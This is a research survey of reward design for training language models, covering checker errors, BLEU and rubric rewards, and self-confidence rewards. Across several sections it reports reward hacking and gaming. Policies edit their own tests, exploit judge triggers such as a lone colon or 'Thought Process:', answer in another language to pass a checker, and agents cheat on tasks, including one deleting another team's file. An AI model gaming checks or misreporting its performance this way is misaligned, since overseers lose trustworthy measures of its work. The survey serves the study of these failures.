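*TinyV* (2025) used language models to re-examine answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, mostly ones that differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. Results also depend heavily on how a checker is configured. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

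When the checker wrongly rejects an answer, the policy learns to avoid something that worked. If the checker rejects every right answer in a GRPO group, the group provides no training signal. Policies can also learn to work around the checker. In one deliberately rigged experiment, a policy began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

*TinyV* adds a small language model that reviews only the answers a rule-based checker rejects. This raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points but made each training step 6% slower. A more accurate checker does not always help much, though. Another model, xVerify, was far better than a standard rule-based checker at classifying answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

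### Wrong work that the checker accepts

A reward based only on the final answer does not depend on how the policy reached it. If a policy guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options, about two of every eight rollouts will be right, and training will make the reasoning in those two more probable, however bad it was. Sound reasoning still gets more reward than guessing on average over many questions, but so does any shortcut that reliably gives the right answer on the training questions, even if it fails elsewhere.

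Developers can train a model to score each step of the reasoning, but the policy can exploit that model as well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained from such a model. In another, using a step-scoring model as the only reward cut accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school math problems, from 71% to 31%.

Tests of code tend to be too lenient, because they cover only some inputs. If the only test of a sorting program is the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 will pass. When researchers added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Having a language model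 write extra tests did not solve the problem, because 62% of those tests rejected the correct patch.

Checkers for logic puzzles can have the same weakness. In one benchmark, models were supposed to find a rule that explains a set of labeled examples, but the checker tested only whether their answers produced the correct labels. Models trained with verifiable rewards learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

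Formal proofs come closest to a perfect check, but the proof assistant Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement. An audit of five benchmarks found some statements that were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others that nobody could prove, which lowers them.

### Which errors do the most damage

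If a checker's mistakes are random, a simple calculation shows how much they matter. Let a be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a right answer earns 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, which leaves 70% of the original difference. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only this difference matters. In theory, the policy learns more slowly as J gets smaller, learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

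Some experiments fit this well. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of 500 math problems. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Random errors also reduce accuracy more when training is short or includes a KL penalty.

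Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In experiments on arithmetic problems, researchers made the checker accept any response containing a particular word. When the word was "python", the share of problems the policy solved on the first try fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was beginning the response with "Certainly", the share stopped rising at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not become more common, because it gave too small an advantage. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the policy already used it.

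This helps explain why lenient tests sometimes do little harm. On one set of programming problems, lenient tests raised the training reward by 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The tests accepted some wrong programs, but the policy apparently did not learn a general way to write such programs.

It also supports DeepSeek's choice. A language model that checks answers against a reference can handle unusual formats, but on the same 500 math problems, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of about 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a J of 0.90. Some model-based checkers will even approve a response that contains only a colon. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with a similar weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

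The worst cases involve a policy that can edit its own tests. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, edited its tests in 99.9% of its runs and solved 1.2% of the problems. A policy can also learn to cheat from another model's examples. Researchers first trained six models on such examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without those examples also learned to cheat, but their performance stopped improving rather than collapsing.

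Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few trained a policy with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### How often current agents cheat

Cheating rates vary widely among recent commercial models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

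The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments. It counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. So these rates cover more than cheating on automatically checked tasks, and they do not show whether a model learned the behavior from a faulty reward.

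In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, making the graders of agent tasks harder to exploit cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, and the agents still completed as many tasks.

### BLEU for chatbots

Open-ended requests have no single correct answer to check against, but strong language models can now write reference answers for them cheaply. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether scoring responses against such references with BLEU, an old word-overlap metric, could replace a reward model.

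The researchers first took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two chatbots' answers and a user's choice between them, and left out ties. Several language models wrote reference answers. With more than one reference, BLEU counts an n-gram that appears in any of them. The researchers also smoothed the scores so that a missing four-word match would not reduce the whole score to zero.

| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
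|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both) |

BLEU with five references came within a few points of two strong reward models. In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer scored higher because its language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion matched the reference. BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways.

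Gemini's references seem to have scored low because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Chang and colleagues think the many unmatched phrases in a long reference hide the useful differences. The brevity penalty probably adds to the problem. Making an answer 10% longer raises the penalty factor by about 16% at a ratio of 1.6, but by about 50% at a ratio of 4.5, where length can easily outweigh content.

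### Training on BLEU again

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They collected 50,000 prompts, mostly for writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt had one reference. People wrote 45% of the references for the original 50,000 prompts, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with the smaller reward model, with random rewards, and by direct imitation of the references.

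The table shows averages over four benchmarks of general requests, all of which use the language model GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Llama is a weaker starting model for this purpose, so the researchers first trained it to imitate answers to all 50,000 prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
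| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, same number of steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

For the larger Qwen model, BLEU helped almost as much as the reward model did. BLEU was clearly behind the reward model on the smaller Qwen and slightly ahead on Llama. The random reward hardly helped the larger Qwen, so the content of the reward mattered. By contrast, in the 2019 translation experiment by Choshen and colleagues, a constant reward raised scores as much as BLEU did. Random rewards can also help some models in mathematics, for reasons that have little to do with the reward.

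BLEU compares less favorably with imitation. After one pass through the data, imitation did worse than BLEU on both Qwen models. But GRPO takes many more training steps per pass, and with the same number of steps, imitation beat BLEU on both. On Llama, a single pass of imitation gave the best result of all. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. Still, anyone who has the references can train on them directly, and these results give little reason to expect BLEU to do better. Sharma, Keh and colleagues similarly found that imitating a strong model often works as well as learning from its comparisons.

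The faster of two BLEU implementations scored an answer in 0.0008 seconds, about a fiftieth of the time the smaller reward model needed. Four commercial models wrote additional references for all 50,000 prompts for about $350 in total.

Two annotators also compared answers from the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the answer from the model trained with the reward model in 47.5% of cases and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they had not helped set up the comparison and did not know which model had written which answer. Their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure corrected for chance) of 0.34. The test makes a large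 difference in quality unlikely but does not establish that the models are equal.

On an automated measure of factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the other two on two sets of questions and matched the model trained with the reward model on a third. The measure checks the individual claims in an answer, so an accurate answer can score well even if it doesn't address the question.

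### Why BLEU did better than in the 2010s

In 2017, using word overlap as a reward led models to write news summaries in fragments. Chang and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Their experiments suggest that the choice of prompts also mattered.

The starting model is probably the most important of these, though no experiment isolates it. Early translation models often gave the best next word so little probability that training never sampled it. A modern model already writes fluent answers, so the rollouts in a group differ more in content and layout, and measuring their overlap with a good reference can distinguish them. The weaker results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and for Llama fit this explanation.

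Training on harder prompts gave much better results. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, which is below the starting model's 34.3. A prompt counted as hard if the model's answer had little overlap with the reference, so the model had the most to learn from the reference on these prompts.

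The evidence on references is more mixed. Chang and colleagues trained on the same 1,000 hard prompts with references from different sources. Training with the original mixture of human and model answers gave the best score, 45.3. Claude's references gave 42.4, only slightly more than the 41.9 from those of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini's long references gave 34.6, almost no improvement. Suitable length in a reference seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the model that wrote it.

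The training was also short, with one pass through 5,000 prompts. The old failures came from optimizing overlap much further, so longer training might bring some of them back. Even with this short training, the smaller BLEU-trained Qwen began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. Models trained with the reward model tended to begin with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues therefore suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency that Qwen already had.

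BLEU rewards similarity to a reference text, so the standard for a good answer comes from whoever wrote the reference, including their mistakes and habits of style. A language model wrote about half of these references, and another language model graded the results. If both are biased toward the same layouts or phrases, the benchmark scores will overstate the improvement, and 120 human comparisons between two trained models are not enough to measure by how much.

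### Getting more from a reference

BLEU gives a matching "of the" the same weight as a matching date. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a more selective method for open-ended text. A language model first extracts checkable points of content and style from each reference. For an answer about an extinct fish, these might include the year of the last sighting and a limit on length. During training, simple rules check each rollout for these points, and the reward combines the content and style scores. The researchers expect this to reduce reward hacking and to use less compute than running a reward model. The rules can still reward only the points the language model extracted, and a policy could earn reward for mentioning the right year in a false sentence.

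Other methods need no checker. In VeriFree, one of several that Gupta and Joshi review, the policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer. If that probability is 0.3, sampling an answer and checking for an exact match would give a reward of 1 about 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the same, but using the probability directly removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

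That works best for short answers, because a longer answer's probability is the product of many token probabilities, and one unlikely token can make it very small. A related method, RLPR, averages the token probabilities instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.08 and the average is 0.63. On general questions, RLPR's score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one.

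Such rewards still score a correct answer too low when it is worded differently from the reference. Published results are also hard to compare because the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders.

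## 2025 to 2026: rewards from written grading criteria

A rubric lists the points that matter in a response but, unlike a reference text, leaves the wording open. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Constitutional AI also used a judge that applied written principles, but those were broad enough to fit any harmful request. A training rubric usually covers a single prompt, so a developer can read it and see why a response scored 0.4.

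### Scoring two medical answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that allows for penalties, which are criteria with negative weights:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + sizes of penalties avoided) / (sizes of all weights added together)

The result is always between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample rubric for the question of how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. The table scores two invented answers on four of the rubric's seven criteria.

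| Criterion | Weight | Points for answer A | Points for answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 5/15 = 0.33 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

Answer A works through the formula in a confident, well-organized page and recommends the full dose of 780. Answer B gives the right dose and the reason for it in two blunt sentences. A judge asked for one overall score might be impressed by A's calculation and give A an 8 and B a 6. B ranks first under the rubric, and anyone who disagrees can point to the criterion they would change.

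The ranking still depends on someone's opinion of what matters. If the formula had a weight of 12 instead of 5, A would beat B by 0.55 to 0.45 with the same verdicts from the judge. The penalty for ignoring the risk is small, so an answer that ignored it but met the other three criteria would still get 0.93. And if B also recommended a harmful second drug, its reward would stay at 0.67, because no criterion covers that.

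### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used language models to write the criteria. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, wrote them for about 20,000 science questions. Both models worked from reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance. They wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

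They tried two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. With explicit summing, the judge marks each criterion and a formula adds the weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With implicit weighing, the judge reads the whole labeled list and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. The baseline judges scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, some with the reference answer and some without it.

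Implicit weighing worked best overall. Compared with the judge that had neither rubric nor reference, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test graded by physicians' criteria, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so 7% would raise a score of 30% to about 32%. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights were easier to interpret but could be brittle and hard to tune. With implicit weighing, people can read the criteria but cannot see how the judge combined them, so they can only partly inspect the reward.

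A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All rubric rewards in this table used implicit weighing.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
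| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a reference or a rubric to the plain judge raised its result by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. The rubric therefore added about 4 points when both methods used a reference. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the judge with a reference, but the difference in this table is 0.3 points.

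Some details of the rubric had little effect on the score. In a related test, removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor pitfall criteria because doing so requires anticipating the policy's mistakes. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than writing a rubric for each prompt.

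Rubrics also made judge models of every size better at telling a practitioner-approved answer from a deliberately altered one, and the smallest models improved most.

However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge would also have scored higher on HealthBench. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because those questions have known answers.

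### Criteria written by physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 as a test, but researchers have since used its prompts to train models. It has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

OpenAI also asked physicians to check whether answers met particular criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were "met", about 35% of pairs of verdicts would disagree by chance. That puts alpha a little below 0.4, which suggests that much of the judgment remains subjective even with experts and written criteria. Alpha was higher for InstructGPT's labelers,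 at roughly 0.46, although the tasks are very different.

GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that grades HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with a macro F1 score of 0.709. For the verdict "met", F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" with equal weight (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). A grader that marked everything as met would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of 0.44.

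Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few unusual physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer prompts could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of it.

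### When judges prefer the model to the expert

A judge can apply a rubric consistently and still rank expert work too low. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from good computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges saw each pair in both orders and preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and judge.

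Standard rubrics made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each missing section, the model's version scored higher than the human author's every time. Li and colleagues found that such rubrics tended to be long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. They rewarded a section that summarized the whole paper and penalized the human author for leaving things out on purpose.

The researchers then had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics to raise the scores of expert sections relative to model-written ones. This took only 52 sections from 13 papers. On the papers held out for validation, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for expert sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for model-written sections. The new criteria favored careful selection, economy and details that belonged in that particular section.

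This procedure assumes that the expert's version is better, so it could also learn to reward harmless habits that only distinguish people from models. It appears to have learned more than that, because human sections' lead over GPT-5.6's grew with paper quality, from 0.37 points in low-quality papers to 0.95 in medium-quality ones and 1.39 in high-quality ones.

Li and colleagues used the new rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the model's score rose from 8.1 to 9.6 on paper sections and from 2.8 to 8.2 on story continuations. On Wikipedia sections it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6, possibly because the training judge was too weak.

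People made only 38 comparisons, all of them blind. In 18, the researchers judged sections of their own papers and preferred the trained model 16 to 2. In the other 20, they preferred its stories 19 to 1. Every comparison was with the untrained Qwen model, so the results are not evidence that the trained model writes as well as an expert. In September 2026, Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out how few human judgments supported this claim.

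The rubric judge measured sentence length poorly, and training also raised the stories' average from 13 words per sentence to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. A short program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

### Gaming the judge and gaming the list

A policy can exploit a rubric reward by getting credit for criteria it has not met, or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in other respects. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions.

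To study the judge's mistakes, they compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they checked the criteria the policy had just begun to get credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
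| GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

Both judges made similar mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In the bicarbonate example, it might give full credit to an answer that recommended a partial correction without giving the reason. In another 35%, it treated the answer as saying something it didn't say, and in the rest it accepted a related topic or concept instead of the exact point.

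The second problem persisted with the better judge. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when they graded without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

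The criteria probably encouraged this, because those that required an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that checked for errors or ruled something out carried 8.6%. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Training raised the share of content criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for errors and exclusions fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

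No humans compared these answers, and Meta's experiment gives good reason to distrust a model's overall preference. But LLM judges usually favor longer answers and here preferred the shorter ones, so that bias cannot explain the result.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the reward to study how policies learn to exploit them. They added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. Across two datasets and four biases, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On an instruction-following dataset, the exploitation began at step 116 for the favored words, step 301 for a required format and step 478 for self-praise.

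The policy learned a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training reinforced both together. Self-praise was rarer in good answers and took longer to learn. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

### Remedies

A stronger judge could help, but using it to grade every rollout would take more compute. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the weaker judge and randomly removed 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge grades all rollouts for a prompt against the same reduced list, so their rewards remain comparable. A single trick, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, is then no longer guaranteed to earn reward at every step.

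Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and measured quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. On science questions, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%, but GPT-4o-mini's score did not show the decline. With dropout, Claude's score ended near 53%. Averaged over the last third of training, 50% dropout raised Claude's score from 50.4% to 57.4%. The gain on medical questions was 2 points, and 50% dropout made no difference for the smallest policy.

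Some rubrics repeat a requirement in several criteria. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. So Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved results further.

Dropout slows the decline but hardly changes the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have helped more, but the developer would need to know when the peak occurred. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much the probability of those answers drops when the rubric is removed. A small drop means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. In all four main runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three strong judges' score. In runs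 with the weak judge, the training reward did not show when that peak occurred.

Developers can also repair defects in the criteria before training begins, and *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for doing so. For tasks with known answers, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) recommends using rubrics in addition to the answer check. Rubrics can penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

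A rubric that was adequate at the start may become outdated as the policy changes. After its first round of training, Meta's paper-writing model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human authors' 10, but its score on the next set of rubrics had dropped from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round of training on both sets reversed the drop.

Ye and Benton (2026) train against a model's scores until the policy begins to over-optimize them. They then collect new written feedback from human experts on a small number of outputs and update the reward before continuing training.

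## 2025 to 2026: rewards without labels, from a model's own confidence and agreement

Answer keys, references and rubrics require a person or another model to decide in advance what a good output looks like. An unsupervised reward requires only the policy's own outputs, so any question can be used for training. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this becomes more attractive as models approach expert ability, because reliable answers become harder to get. However, a policy trained this way can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

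### Four ways to score a model's own output

Most of these rewards measure either how sure the policy was while writing or how often its rollouts agree. For a rollout of T tokens, let pₜ be the policy's probability distribution for token t. The main formulas are

self-certainty = average over the T tokens of KL(U ‖ pₜ)

token-entropy reward = −(average over the T tokens of H(pₜ))

sequence probability = p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T)

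majority vote = 1 if the final answer is the most common one among N rollouts, otherwise 0

U is the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and self-certainty measures how far the policy's next-token distribution is from U. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If a vocabulary has only three tokens and the policy gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 0.64 and the self-certainty is 0.51. If the policy gives each a third, the entropy rises to 1.10 and the self-certainty drops to 0. Both rewards favor the first case. Sequence probability depends only on the probabilities of the tokens the policy generated, and a common variant averages their log-probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

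Majority voting rewards rollouts for their final answers, regardless of wording. If five of eight rollouts end in 12 and three end in 15, the five that end in 12 get a reward of 1, even if 15 is correct.

### Early gains

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for majority voting in *TTRL*. The method, short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a policy on a test's questions without showing it the answers. The policy writes 64 solutions to each question, a program finds the most common answer, and 32 of the solutions go into the GRPO update. The researchers trained separately on each benchmark, including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2024, a harder exam for strong high-school students.

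| Model | MATH-500 before | After | AIME 2024 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% | 83.4% | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% | 80.5% | 7.9% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.7% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 40.8% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 0% |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when the researchers trained it on the same questions with the correct answers. A model that only learned to repeat its old majority answers would get no higher than its old majority-vote accuracy, but on another competition set, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that level.

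Voting helped even on AIME, where the majority answer was initially right on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 12 and eight rollouts give 9, 9, 4, 7, 15, 20, 31 and 40. The vote wrongly picks 9, but the six other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. Counted this way, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training. But this figure overstates how useful the rewards are. With the true answer, all eight rollouts would get 0 and GRPO would learn nothing from them, whereas the vote makes 9 more probable.

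Part of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so something other than difficulty was lowering its accuracy. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its answers to them averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. The model had probably learned to finish its answers in the expected format. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

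Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a related objection to several papers from this period. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no further training. Some papers measured their gains against a lower baseline than that.

Early results for confidence rewards were also promising. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) used the model's self-certainty as the only reward. It reported that this matched GRPO with true answers on mathematics and gave competitive results on programming and instruction following.

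### Sharpening

He and colleagues explain what these rewards have in common with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. A majority-vote reward multiplies the probability of every text with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the others alone before rescaling. If the majority answer has a share p of the policy's probability, its new share is

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

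With β = 1, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.64. If each new round starts from the updated policy, the share rises to 0.83 and then 0.93. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Real updates move only part of the way to each optimum, so the share rises more slowly. But it still approaches 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update increases its share. A KL penalty measured from the original model would hold the share at 0.64 in this example, but developers usually set β well below 1 or drop the penalty.

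He and colleagues call this process sharpening and show that the confidence rewards also lead to it. Sharpening can be useful. If a policy's single answers are right 50% of the time and its majority answers 70% of the time, complete sharpening raises single-answer accuracy by 20 points. After that, more training on the same questions brings no further gain, and the policy always gives the wrong answer to questions where its majority answer was wrong.

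### Rise and fall

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on about 17,000 math problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on true answers on three competition benchmarks, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising.

Experiments with five rewards varied the sampling temperature, update batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. With the most stable settings found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

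The rewards failed in different ways, which follow from their formulas. Sequence probability led to very short answers, because every additional token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 50-token answer 0.005. Averaging over tokens removes the incentive to be short but rewards repetition, because the next token is easy to predict once a text starts repeating itself. The two rewards based on average entropy and average log-probability therefore produced repetitive text. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly.

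*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same sequence for programming. Four confidence rewards helped early in training by reducing uncertainty, but longer training risked reinforcing wrong solutions.

To see the effect on individual questions, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training raised the probability of the answer that was already most probable.

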